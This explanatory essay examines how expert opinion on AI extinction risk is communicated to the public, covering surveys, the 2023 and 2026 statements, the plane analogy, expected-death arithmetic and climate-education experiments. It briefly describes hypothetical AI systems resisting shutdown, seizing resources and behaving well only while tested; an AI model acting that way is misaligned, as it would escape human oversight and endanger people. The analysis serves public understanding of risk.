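# Persuading the public with what AI researchers believe about extinction risk

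## The message and where it came from

Since 2023, campaigners, authors and some researchers have tried to use experts' beliefs to convince the public that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. They often say that most AI researchers believe AI could end the world, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of it, or that leading experts have signed a warning. They usually leave out the technical reasons for the belief, so listeners have to decide how much weight to give the researchers' opinions.

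### Three different claims

"Most AI researchers believe AI could end the world" is a claim about how many people hold a view. The word "could" leaves the probability open, so a researcher who puts the chance at one in a thousand can agree, and so can one who expects it to happen. Katja Grace, who co-authored a large survey of AI researchers, gave a careful version when she told reporters that "most AI researchers don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity" (quoted in Breezy Scroll). Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a much stronger version in September 2026, writing that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Fortune, 2026).

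"Half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance" adds a probability to the head count. Those researchers might still all expect humanity to survive, since someone who says 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely as extinction. "Leading experts signed a warning" is about particular people and includes neither a share of the field nor a probability. A list of names also doesn't show how many others read the text and declined to sign.

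In an imaginary field of 100 researchers, 90 put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and ten put it at 50%. All of them believe that AI could end the world. Only a tenth give it a chance of 10% or more, so the claim that half of researchers do is false in this field. If those ten are famous, a warning signed by them is still easy to get, and easy to mistake for the view of the whole field.

A newer kind of claim is about which policies researchers support. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. A researcher might want this because they worry about fraud or job losses, even if they don't think extinction is likely.

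### The survey claim of 2023

The 10% figure became famous through a talk that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against the harms of digital technology, and many people knew them from the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. The page for the podcast version of the talk, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), lists as its first takeaway that half of AI researchers see a chance of 10% or more that humans "will go extinct from their inability to control AI".

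In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Harris illustrated the figure on stage by asking the audience to imagine a plane. Would they board it if half of the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance of everyone on board going down? Much of the message's persuasive force came from this comparison, which makes the estimate sound firmer than it was. Aircraft engineers can draw on tests and accident records, while AI researchers in 2023 were guessing about machines that nobody had built. Mathias Sundin, a Swedish writer, compared this to asking the Wright brothers how safe a jumbo jet would be.

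The talk dealt mostly with how fast companies were releasing AI products and what that might do to society. Raskin spent only a few sentences on extinction. In his scenario, AI becomes smarter than people and starts to improve itself, someone wishes to be the richest person in the world, and the AI grants the wish by killing everyone else. He called this a real concern but said, "That's not what we're here to talk about". So the speakers who did most to spread the figure used it to show that insiders were worried, and then moved on to other dangers.

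The figure came from a 2022 survey of people who had published at two machine learning conferences. Respondents estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The slogan mentioned only extinction. An *extinction-level outcome*, in the survey's sense, also includes a future in which people live on but have permanently lost all power over their affairs. Two estimates that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, gave in 2023 show how much the wording of the event can matter. He put the probability that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%, and the probability that humanity has by then irreversibly spoiled its future in some way at 46%.

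The wording changed further as people repeated the claim. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, traced it from Harris to the physicist Max Tegmark, who left out the part about control, and to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote of "over 700 top academics". Sundin objected that only 162 people had answered the question. When Harris and Raskin appeared on NBC in 2023, the presenter told viewers of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction", according to the transcript in *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That phrase matches a separate question in the same survey. A similar change occurs in academic writing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, present the share of survey respondents who gave at least a 10% chance as a share "of the field".

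### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their largest systems for six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which asked for no particular action. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...".

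Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories at the launch. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on the methods behind modern AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, did not sign, and neither did any leader of Meta, where he worked. Some signatories were not AI experts, such as the singer Grimes and a former president of Estonia. The center sorted the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures".

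The center explained the statement's modest purpose in a preamble. Many people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, so a short statement might "open up discussion". It would also create *common knowledge* that a growing number of experts took those risks seriously, which means that each of them would know that the others knew. On this account, the statement was first meant for people who were already worried but kept quiet. It has also been used to persuade a sceptical public, which is harder.

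DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk does not specify the dangers, how severe they are, how to reduce them or who should do so. The statement also gives no probability, which allowed people with very different estimates to sign it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a companion page to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, collects estimates from people who signed. Bengio said around 20%, Hinton more than 50%, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, more than 80%.

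The same page starts with a survey figure, followed by individual estimates and then the names on the statement. Yet its writers object in a footnote to quoting a single *p(doom)*, an informal estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or something as bad. One person may give a high number because they think nothing could prevent the catastrophe, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. Those beliefs call for very different responses, and the number doesn't show which one a researcher holds.

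The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made the statement sound stronger than it was. Its headline was "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had agreed only that the risk deserves priority alongside nuclear war. Someone could accept that while thinking the risk from AI is much smaller.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

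Three years later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a warning, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. A day after publication, the count had passed 1,200. The signatories write that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, meaning that AI systems would design and train their successors. They see "a real risk" that progress then speeds up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no means of slowing everyone together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing development.

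The word "extinction" does not appear in the statement, and there is no probability in it. Nor do the signatories ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause", according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*. They wanted the option of one. That distinction was lost within a day in ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story whose headline turned a request for brakes into a request to use them. (Amodei did urge companies to slow the pace of development in September, in an essay of his own.)

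Some signatories went further in personal comments beneath the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race towards the point where AI's power to build better AI runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate". Laura Weidinger of Google, who also signed, wrote only that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people should be deliberate about introducing it. Citing the statement as a warning of extinction from 1,171 insiders therefore attributes Gao's view to Weidinger.

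The 2023 sentence named extinction as a risk but didn't say how AI would cause it. The employees' later statement describes a cause, which is AI research that speeds itself up under competition. Its account ends at loss of control, before anyone comes to harm, so neither text fully explains how AI would lead to extinction.

### Testimony, causal accounts and technical detail

Four terms help distinguish these messages. A *consensus message* states how far experts agree on a claim, usually with a number such as "half of AI researchers". *Expert testimony* is an expert's stated belief, offered without its supporting evidence as a reason for others to believe it. The 2023 statement is testimony, and so is a consensus message, which reports the testimony of many people. A *causal account* is a plain description of how AI could cause extinction. *Technical detail* is explanation that requires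 knowledge of how developers build, train or test AI systems.

People who defend leaving out the technical detail often leave out the causal account along with it, although a listener needs no training to follow one. The extinction claim can come at any of three levels. At its barest it is testimony alone:

> Many leading AI scientists believe that AI could cause human extinction.

Two more sentences supply a causal account:

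> Many leading AI scientists believe AI could cause human extinction. Companies are trying to build machines that can plan and invent better than any person, and nobody knows how to make sure such machines will do what we want. A machine like that with a goal of its own could take over the things people need to live and stop anyone from switching it off.

A technical explanation takes up the weakest link in that story, the claim that nobody knows how to control such machines:

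Developers shape a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human evaluators compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training adjusts the first model's parameters towards answers that the second model scores highly. This rewards whatever the evaluators approve of. Once a system's work is too complex for them to judge, a plan that only looks safe can score as well as a safe one, and a system that behaves well only during tests can score as well as one that always does. Developers cannot yet reliably read a system's goals from its parameters, so they might release a system that only appears safe without realising it.

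Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the core of this argument in 2023, when he said that current methods depend on people supervising AI, and that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The technical version is longer and harder to follow than the plain one. It explains why control might fail but, unlike the plain version, does not explain how anybody would die.

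The Center for AI Safety now recommends something near the middle level. Its guide for supporters, *How to discuss AI Risks*, advises them to skip the jargon and offers two model sentences, one saying that many experts expect AI far smarter than humans soon and the other that there is "a good chance that we won't be able to control what they do". The first again relies on testimony, and the second doesn't explain how losing control would lead to harm. News outlets have tried to fill in the rest. The day after Coxon's warning, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) set out to answer the question "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?"

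One question about the message is whether people who hear what AI researchers believe come to share the belief, worry about the risk, or support doing something about it. Another is whether the message should persuade them. That depends on whether it accurately reports what researchers think, and whether the fact that they think it gives people who can't check their reasons a good reason to worry. The two questions need separate answers because an exaggerated count of the researchers who hold the belief might persuade people, while an accurate one might not.

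## The case for relying on what AI researchers believe

Most people could not check the calculations behind a bridge or the trials behind a medicine, so they trust the people who can. Defenders of the consensus message ask the public to treat AI researchers the same way. Their argument has four premises:

1. Many AI researchers assign a real probability, of several per cent or more, to an extinction-level outcome.
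2. AI researchers are better placed than the public to judge that probability.
3. A person who cannot check the arguments should give weight to the beliefs of people who can.
4. Even a small chance of extinction warrants action.

If all four are true, someone who knows nothing about machine learning still has a good reason to want governments or companies to act.

### Which premises are questions of fact

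Surveys can settle whether researchers assign such probabilities. Whether they judge better than the public is also a factual question, but a much harder one, because there is no record of past extinctions to score them against. The premise about giving weight is a rule for forming beliefs, so no survey could confirm it. The premise about small chances is mostly a judgement about which risks are tolerable, though it also depends on whether any available action would lower the risk and what people would have to give up for it.

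A shorter version of the argument appears in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey behind the 10% figure. It names AI researchers, forecasting experts, specialists in AI risk and some social scientists as the people best placed to judge. The median estimate in these groups for the chance of extinction or something similar is often between 0.4% and 5%. The list also gives a counterargument: most of these groups have never demonstrated skill at forecasting, and none is known to have shown it for speculative events more than five years away. The survey report, in a passage Gizmodo quoted, claimed only that researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them "in a good position to make educated guesses".

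*Deference* means moving one's belief towards an expert's because the expert holds it, and it comes in degrees. Suppose a woman thinks the chance of extinction from AI is 0.1%. She learns that the median researcher says 5%, and she gives that figure a tenth of the weight in her new estimate. Her new estimate is about 0.6%, six times her original one, though she still thinks the researchers probably exaggerate. If 0.6% is enough to warrant action, defenders of the message need no more deference than this.

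People who already know the technical arguments tend to find the argument from expert opinion weak. When *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* appeared on LessWrong, an online forum long interested in AI risk, readers voted on the arguments, and a commenter was surprised that expert opinion came last. Another replied that it is an argument for people who are "not themselves particularly informed about the topic", which is hardly an objection when the audience is the general public. A third commenter made the more serious objection that five years earlier, one could have made a good case that experts nearly all agreed there was no such risk, so a listener who deferred to them would have felt reassured. Surveys cast some doubt on this. The median answer was already 5% in 2016, so the supposed agreement that AI was safe may have been an impression that few people had checked.

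### Katja Grace's modest version

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, draws a more modest conclusion from the numbers than many who quote them. The survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that people have often assumed nobody in the field does, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. She concludes that the concern deserves serious investigation, and she thinks urgent, more careful analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact figures.

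This version of the argument can hold even if the survey is quite inaccurate, because a modest number of exceptions refutes the claim that nobody in the field is worried. In 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers and heard back from 2,778. At least half of those, roughly 1,300 people, gave a probability of 5% or more. Even if every researcher who didn't reply thought the chance was zero, about one in 15 of those contacted would still have put it at 5% or higher. The argument requires only that these 1,300 people know the technology and do not find the idea absurd, not that they are good forecasters.

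Grace also argues that no one can avoid guessing. A government that lets a technology spread quickly is betting that its harms will be small, whether or not anyone writes down a probability. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people will often be better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

Many people evidently still held the old assumption in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a panic after millions discovered that leading AI researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction. The modest version was news to them. But a listener who already knows that some researchers are worried gains little from hearing it again, and needs another reason to go from "worth investigating" to "likely enough to fear".

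### Expert names on the book's website

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have technical arguments of their own, but their website also cites the authority of other experts. Its page of expert estimates lists each person's credentials. Hinton has a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award, Bengio is "the most cited living scientist", and Stuart Russell co-wrote the leading undergraduate textbook on AI. The estimates are much less impressive than the credentials. Jan Leike, who used to co-lead OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, accepted a range of 10% to 90%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in 2011 "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

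Yudkowsky and Soares distrust single p(doom) figures partly because they think such figures could help cause the disaster. People who take a high number to mean that nobody can prevent a catastrophe may give up on one they could have stopped. They also complain that people in Silicon Valley trade these numbers "a bit like baseball cards" and forget that they are talking about everyone's death. They don't vouch for any of the estimates, but they ask readers to take them as a report of "a genuine emergency" from across the field. They say that even a 5% chance of disaster is far more than enough to justify shutting down AI research at once.

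That conclusion is much stronger than Grace's but rests on the same kind of evidence. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another page on the book's website, calls the figures "just researchers' guesses" and allows that they may be nonsense. Such guesses can refute the claim that nobody is worried, but they are a poor basis for closing a whole field. To justify that, Yudkowsky and Soares need their own arguments about how a superhuman AI would behave.

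Researchers may also not believe the estimates they give in surveys. In the discussion around *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant remarked that machine learning researchers sound far too calm in public for a group in which half see a 10% chance of catastrophe. Another took this to mean that people will give a number in a survey without believing it. If so, the first premise of the argument is doubtful. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. They suspect that some executives and researchers accept the danger in the abstract without feeling it, but they also think that people who work around a risk get used to it. An engineer who has stopped noticing a danger may still have estimated it correctly, so calm behaviour alone doesn't show that researchers disbelieve their own estimates.

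### The plane comparison

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) opened their New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, with the question Harris had asked his audience, about a plane that half of its engineers give a 10% chance of crashing. They wrote that companies developing large language models are in "a race to put all of humanity on that plane".

The comparison works because people accept so little risk from aircraft. Noetel (2026), a psychologist at the University of Queensland, gives the risk of death on a commercial flight as one in 30 million in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. A 10% risk is three million times higher. Yudkowsky and Soares write that bridge engineers aim for less than a one in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, and 10% is ten thousand times that. Noetel also reports on a survey of 933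 Australians in which 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. So when a researcher says "only 10%", most listeners are comparing it with far smaller risks.

It also shows why disagreement among experts is no reason to board. Suppose the other half of the engineers say the plane cannot crash, and the passenger trusts every engineer equally. The average estimate is then at least 5%, still 1.5 million times the ordinary risk. The passenger can decide not to board without finding out who is right.

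The comparison is a weaker guide to how reliable the estimates are. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) called it "wildly misleading" the day after the essay appeared, because the AI estimates, unlike those of aircraft engineers, are "just made-up numbers". He also argued that an airline gains nothing by telling passengers that flying is dangerous, whereas AI experts benefit when the public thinks their technology is immensely powerful. The people surveyed in 2022 had published conference papers, and calling them the engineers who built the plane overstates how well most of them knew the technology.

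Defenders can answer that a missing safety record shouldn't reassure a passenger. An engineer who says "I have no idea whether it will fly" gives as good a reason to stay off as one who says "10%". Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that guesses in an immature field are probably too low. They imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge and puts the chance of unexpected obstacles at 20% at worst. An experienced client would assume it was much higher. This is plausible for building schedules, which often overrun, but nobody has comparable evidence about predictions of extinction, which could be too high or too low.

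Axios offered a more careful comparison in September 2026. In its version, Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. This avoids falsely suggesting that the dangerous machine already exists and that engineers have tested it. Axios also noted that inside an AI company "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear a safety warning. The outsiders aren't mistaken, because someone whose life is at stake has reason to care about a 10% risk even if the estimate comes mostly from ignorance.

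The choice about AI also differs from a passenger's choice in one respect that makes the real situation worse than the imaginary one. A nervous flyer can go home while other people take the flight, but no individual can opt out of an AI that kills everyone. This is why Harari and colleagues object to companies making the decision for all of humanity.

But a passenger can safely stay at home, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom denies that humanity can safely do without AI. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a sufficiently advanced AI might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares the decision to risky heart surgery instead. A patient may reasonably accept a substantial chance of dying in surgery if the untreated illness will kill them anyway.

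His simplest model compares life expectancies. It assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would let them live about 1,400 years if it went well. Let *x* be the probability that launching it immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%. When Bostrom allows for the possibility of waiting while safety research makes progress, his models often recommend some delay if the initial risk is high, typically of a few years. All of this counts only people who are alive now. Someone who also cares about the generations that extinction would prevent should accept far less risk.

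Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out what people want and whether they have agreed to the risk. He thinks that most people would angrily reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a chance to live to 1,000, and that companies should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble. Noetel's survey lends him some support. Half the respondents would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and extended lives by 20 years, although Bostrom's formula would allow a risk 33 times as high for the extra years alone. This suggests that the plane comparison describes how people think about such risks better than the surgery comparison does, though quick answers to a survey in one country don't prove that Bostrom's calculation is wrong.

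### What a 5% chance amounts to

The premise that even a small chance warrants action has a simple calculation behind it. *Expected deaths* are the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability that they do. With a 5% chance of extinction and 8 billion people alive, this gives

0.05 × 8,000,000,000 = 400,000,000.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Where the figure comes from |
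|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | The plane comparison |
| 5% | 400 million | The median answer in the 2023 survey |
| 1% | 80 million | A level that Bengio calls unacceptable |
| 0.4% | 32 million | The low end of AI Impacts' range |

Fortune (2025) quoted Bengio as saying that extinction is so bad that even a 1% chance of it is "not acceptable". The table shows why someone might agree, since even a 0.4% chance means tens of millions of expected deaths. A policy that cut the risk from 5% to 4.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation.

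The figure of 400 million is the expected number of deaths, not a forecast, since in this simple case either nobody dies or everybody does. Noetel's comparison of the risk from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day is misleading for the same reason. Daily crashes would leave wreckage and data, and airlines would ground the planes within a week. The survey's median also covers outcomes other than extinction. Grace says it is unclear how much of the 5% respondents meant for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. If it were a fifth, the expected deaths would fall to 80 million.

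The calculation also doesn't show which action to take, because the same 5% risk can support very different policies. Four fifths of Noetel's respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If that catastrophe is extinction and, very optimistically, a successful AI would end all other deaths from the day of its launch, launching now would lead to 400 million expected deaths. Waiting would lead to 40 million from the smaller risk, plus about 620 million from other causes during the ten years, so the delay would cause more deaths than it prevents. If AI would prevent only half of the other deaths, the delay causes slightly fewer deaths than launching now, and if future generations count as well, the delay is much the better choice.

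### Whether any speculative fear would win

Critics say that this arithmetic also supports absurd conclusions. A one in a million chance that a physics experiment destroys the Earth comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and nobody can easily show that the chance is lower. In the extreme case, which philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so enormous that, however unlikely the story is, the expected harm outweighs the loss of your wallet. Counting future generations makes the problem worse. Häggström cites an older claim of Bostrom's that reducing the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Even Häggström, who is very worried about AI, wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking that literally.

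Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part in Grace's survey and later regretted it, made a related complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He said the survey encourages "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen. If respondents are only imagining a disaster, multiplying their probability estimates by 8 billion makes their speculation look like a measurement.

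Defenders reply that 5% is far higher than the mugger's one in a trillion, and that people routinely insure themselves against events less likely than 5%. They add that experts in the relevant subject dismiss most speculative fears but not this one, so requiring expert testimony keeps the premise about small chances from applying to every frightening story. This is a good reply, but it works only if researchers who answer "5%" mean a probability of roughly 5%.

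There is some evidence that estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. If the AI researchers' median estimate fell by a factor of a million, expected deaths would fall from 400 million to 400.

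Grace doubts that this explains her results. She argues that a respondent who meant 0.0001% would naturally write 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or more, which nobody would write for a minuscule chance. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't. As far as she knows, only one experiment has found the effect. These are fair reasons to think that respondents meant roughly what they wrote, but they don't show that respondents had good grounds for it. Someone with no grounds at all might also write 5% for an event they think unlikely but can't rule out.

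How much this matters depends on what the listener is asked to support. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio accepts that experts disagree about the probabilities, but says that extinction risks in general deserve special attention "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". Research into whether a danger is real costs little compared with the possible loss, so even an uncertain estimate of 5% justifies it. Closing down an industry costs far more, so a listener can reasonably ask for better evidence than the guesses of people who work in it.

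## The case for explaining how AI could cause extinction

Some people who take the danger seriously think the consensus message is a poor way to convey it. They accept that researchers' beliefs are evidence, but think that someone who hears only the beliefs has too little information to judge the danger. Most of them want the message to explain how AI could cause extinction, as the two plain sentences added to the testimony do in the three-level example above. This explanation wouldn't require the public to learn how developers train models.

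### What a bare warning leaves out

This complaint dates back to the one-sentence statement of 2023. A professor of AI wrote in the online magazine Freethink that a warning without a scenario alarms people but gives them nothing to do. TechRadar's *Experts warn that AI is an extinction level threat* compared the signatories to a car manufacturer who yells, as you drive off the lot, that the car may kill you and everyone you know. A driver who hears that doesn't know what to do about it.

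Voters who know only that researchers put the chance of extinction at 5% can't tell which policies address the danger. If the main danger is that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, stricter checks on companies that sell DNA would help. If it is that AI systems will escape human control, those checks would do much less, and limits on training new systems might matter more. In their July 2026 statement, the employees ask for tools to pace AI development, and their request makes sense because they also describe AI research speeding itself up.

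People who believe something only on authority can't judge for themselves when another authority disagrees. Someone who fears AI because Geoffrey Hinton does will sooner or later hear from Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and dismisses the danger. She can count the experts on each side, but she can't tell whether Hinton or LeCun is mistaken. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes an experiment on climate beliefs with 207 Americans, some of whom saw a message about the scientific consensus and then a fabricated petition suggesting that thousands of scientists rejected it. The petition lowered their estimates of how much scientists agree and, to a lesser extent, their belief that the climate is changing.

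The last argument is that people deserve reasons, whether or not reasons persuade them. Clark wrote in *Climate Change and Conceptual Change*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, that a free society has to convince or coerce its members before they will act on global warming. Clark saw a "democratic appeal" in education, and noted that many climate communicators had settled on emotional persuasion instead. A government that bans a technology without explaining the danger treats its citizens in much the same way. This is a good objection to using testimony alone, but it doesn't show that testimony is weak evidence. A patient has a right to hear the reasons for a diagnosis even when it is sensible to take the doctor's word for it.

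### The two-paragraph argument

*The two paragraph argument for AI risk*, a LessWrong post, explains how AI could become dangerous in few enough words to paste into an online discussion or paraphrase aloud. It first describes an AI that could achieve any goal it was given better than people could, which would be frightening because whatever it tried to do would happen. Goals that can't backfire are hard to specify, as stories about magic wishes illustrate, and current methods of training neural networks are very bad at specifying goals precisely. The post compares such an AI to a genie that can't hear you clearly. The second paragraph concedes that today's systems fall far short of this, but adds that nothing in physics or mathematics rules it out and that progress in AI often surprises people. Since nobody knows how much time is left, the post argues, people need a good plan before someone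 builds such a machine.

The argument cites no experts and uses almost no jargon. It never describes how anyone would die, and ends with things going "very badly". The person who posted it had used versions of it online and in conversation, and reported that people usually responded well.

It went over less well on LessWrong. One commenter objected that an AI could not do whatever it tried, since it couldn't travel faster than light or destroy the sun within a second of being switched on. The commenter said the argument would have to name goals that a realistic AI could achieve and show that destroying humanity is one of them. The same commenter dismissed the genie as "fictional evidence" and pointed out that laws have loopholes too, but none that would excuse a killing spree in broad daylight. Another said that a superintelligent machine needn't take a wish literally, because only a stupid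 one would have to. A third thought that GPT-4 could already understand what people want at a common-sense level, but that nobody had yet proved we can make an AI care about it.

The third comment improves the argument considerably. The genie suggests a machine that misunderstands its instructions, whereas the more serious worry is a machine that understands them but has a different goal. A listener will then ask why it would have a different goal, and a full answer requires technical detail about what training rewards. *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk* also becomes more technical when corrected. It describes an AI that single-mindedly pursues a goal humans give it. A correction alongside it adds that even if people had found a safe goal, nobody would know how to build an AI that pursues it, and then restates the point in terms of "inner" and "outer" optimisation. The correction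 is important, but many of the explainer's intended readers would not follow it.

The person who posted the two paragraphs also asked for better wording, and most of the suggestions relied on experts. One commenter suggested a campaign group's paragraph in which AI executives say they might soon build "godlike AI" and admit that humanity might go extinct, as well as a passage from a talk in which Eliezer Yudkowsky said there is no scientific consensus on how things will go well. The last suggestion was to "appeal to authority" by linking to the 2023 statement. *Why might AI be a x-risk?* (2023), a request for succinct explanations on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew a similar reply. A commenter recommended a chapter of *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's future, after trying it on two 55-year-olds, and praised its list of reputable people who endorse AI safety.

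A short argument for extinction risk relies on experts because it has no room to support its premises. A listener who doubts that anyone could build an AI capable of causing extinction needs either a much longer explanation or somebody's word for it. Explaining how extinction could happen therefore still relies on testimony, but it breaks one large claim into smaller ones, and the listener can ask who would know about each. For example, AI researchers are the right people to ask whether developers can give a neural network a precise goal, but they have no special knowledge of whether a machine could defeat an army.

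Other writers have tried to improve the short version. *Meta on the simplest case for AI catastrophe* (2026) lists common faults of introductions, including needless detail, complicated analogies, insider jargon and sounding like science fiction, which it says is no longer necessary. *The basic case for doom* makes its argument in a few steps, without parables or metaphors, beginning with the claims that people will build superintelligent AI and that it will pursue long-term goals. Neither measures how readers respond, and two 55-year-olds are a very small sample.

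### Experiments on explaining global warming

Better evidence comes from global warming, whose mechanism is well established but unknown to most people. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark began by surveying 270 people in San Diego. Only 12% could say even roughly that gases in the atmosphere trap heat, and 74% wrongly considered damage to the ozone layer a major cause of warming. Yet 80% accepted that the planet was warming. Most of them believed this without knowing how warming works, which suggests that testimony alone can persuade many people.

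Ranney and Clark then wrote a 400-word explanation of global warming, which can be summarized as follows. The Earth absorbs sunlight and gives the energy back as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared light, so the energy escapes slowly. When people add more of these gases, it escapes more slowly and the planet warms. Participants rated their acceptance of global warming on a scale from 1 to 9 before and after reading the explanation. Other groups estimated some statistics and then saw the true values.

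| Participants | What they saw | Before | After | Some days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Berkeley students | The 400 words | 6.20 | 6.54 | 6.44 |
| 38 online workers | The 400 words | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 38 online workers | Seven representative statistics | 6.4 | 6.8 | Not measured |
| 45 Berkeley students | Two misleading statistics | 6.5 | 6.2 | Not measured |

The explanation taught people much more than it persuaded them. The 80 students' scores on a test of the mechanism rose from 3.8 to 6.5 out of 9, while their acceptance rose by a third of a point. Because most of the experiments surveyed the same people before and after the explanation, some participants may have raised their ratings to please the researchers. Ranney and Clark had some students skip the first survey to check for this, and found no sign of it. Conservatives gained about as much as liberals.

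The statistics worked at least as well as the explanation, and one of the seven statistics was about scientific agreement. So people may respond to many kinds of relevant information, including a consensus message. The misleading statistics moved people in the wrong direction. They were true but cherry-picked, such as a slight cooling between 1940 and 1975. Even when listeners are given facts to judge for themselves, whoever chooses the facts can influence their judgment.

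Ranney and Clark think a mechanism is special because it can "break ties". When two people argue about evidence for warming, they often cite competing authorities or question each other's motives. A doubter who is given a mechanism has to say which step fails, and people who deny global warming have no reasonable alternative mechanism. This is an attractive way to deal with rival experts, but it fits AI less well because sceptics about extinction do have a rival account. They say that developers train AI to be helpful, and that a machine clever enough to be dangerous is also clever enough to understand what people meant. A listener who hears both accounts may still not know which to believe.

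### Later replications

Some later studies found stronger effects. In three experiments, Weber and Perkins (2020) found that messages explaining the greenhouse effect changed beliefs more than messages about the consequences of warming did, especially among conservatives. *Increasing People's Acceptance of Anthropogenic Climate Change with Scientific Facts* (Taube, Ranney and colleagues, 2023) describes an independent replication by Joslyn and Demnitz, in which an adapted version of the explanation raised the amount people would give to a climate cause, again with the largest effect among conservatives.

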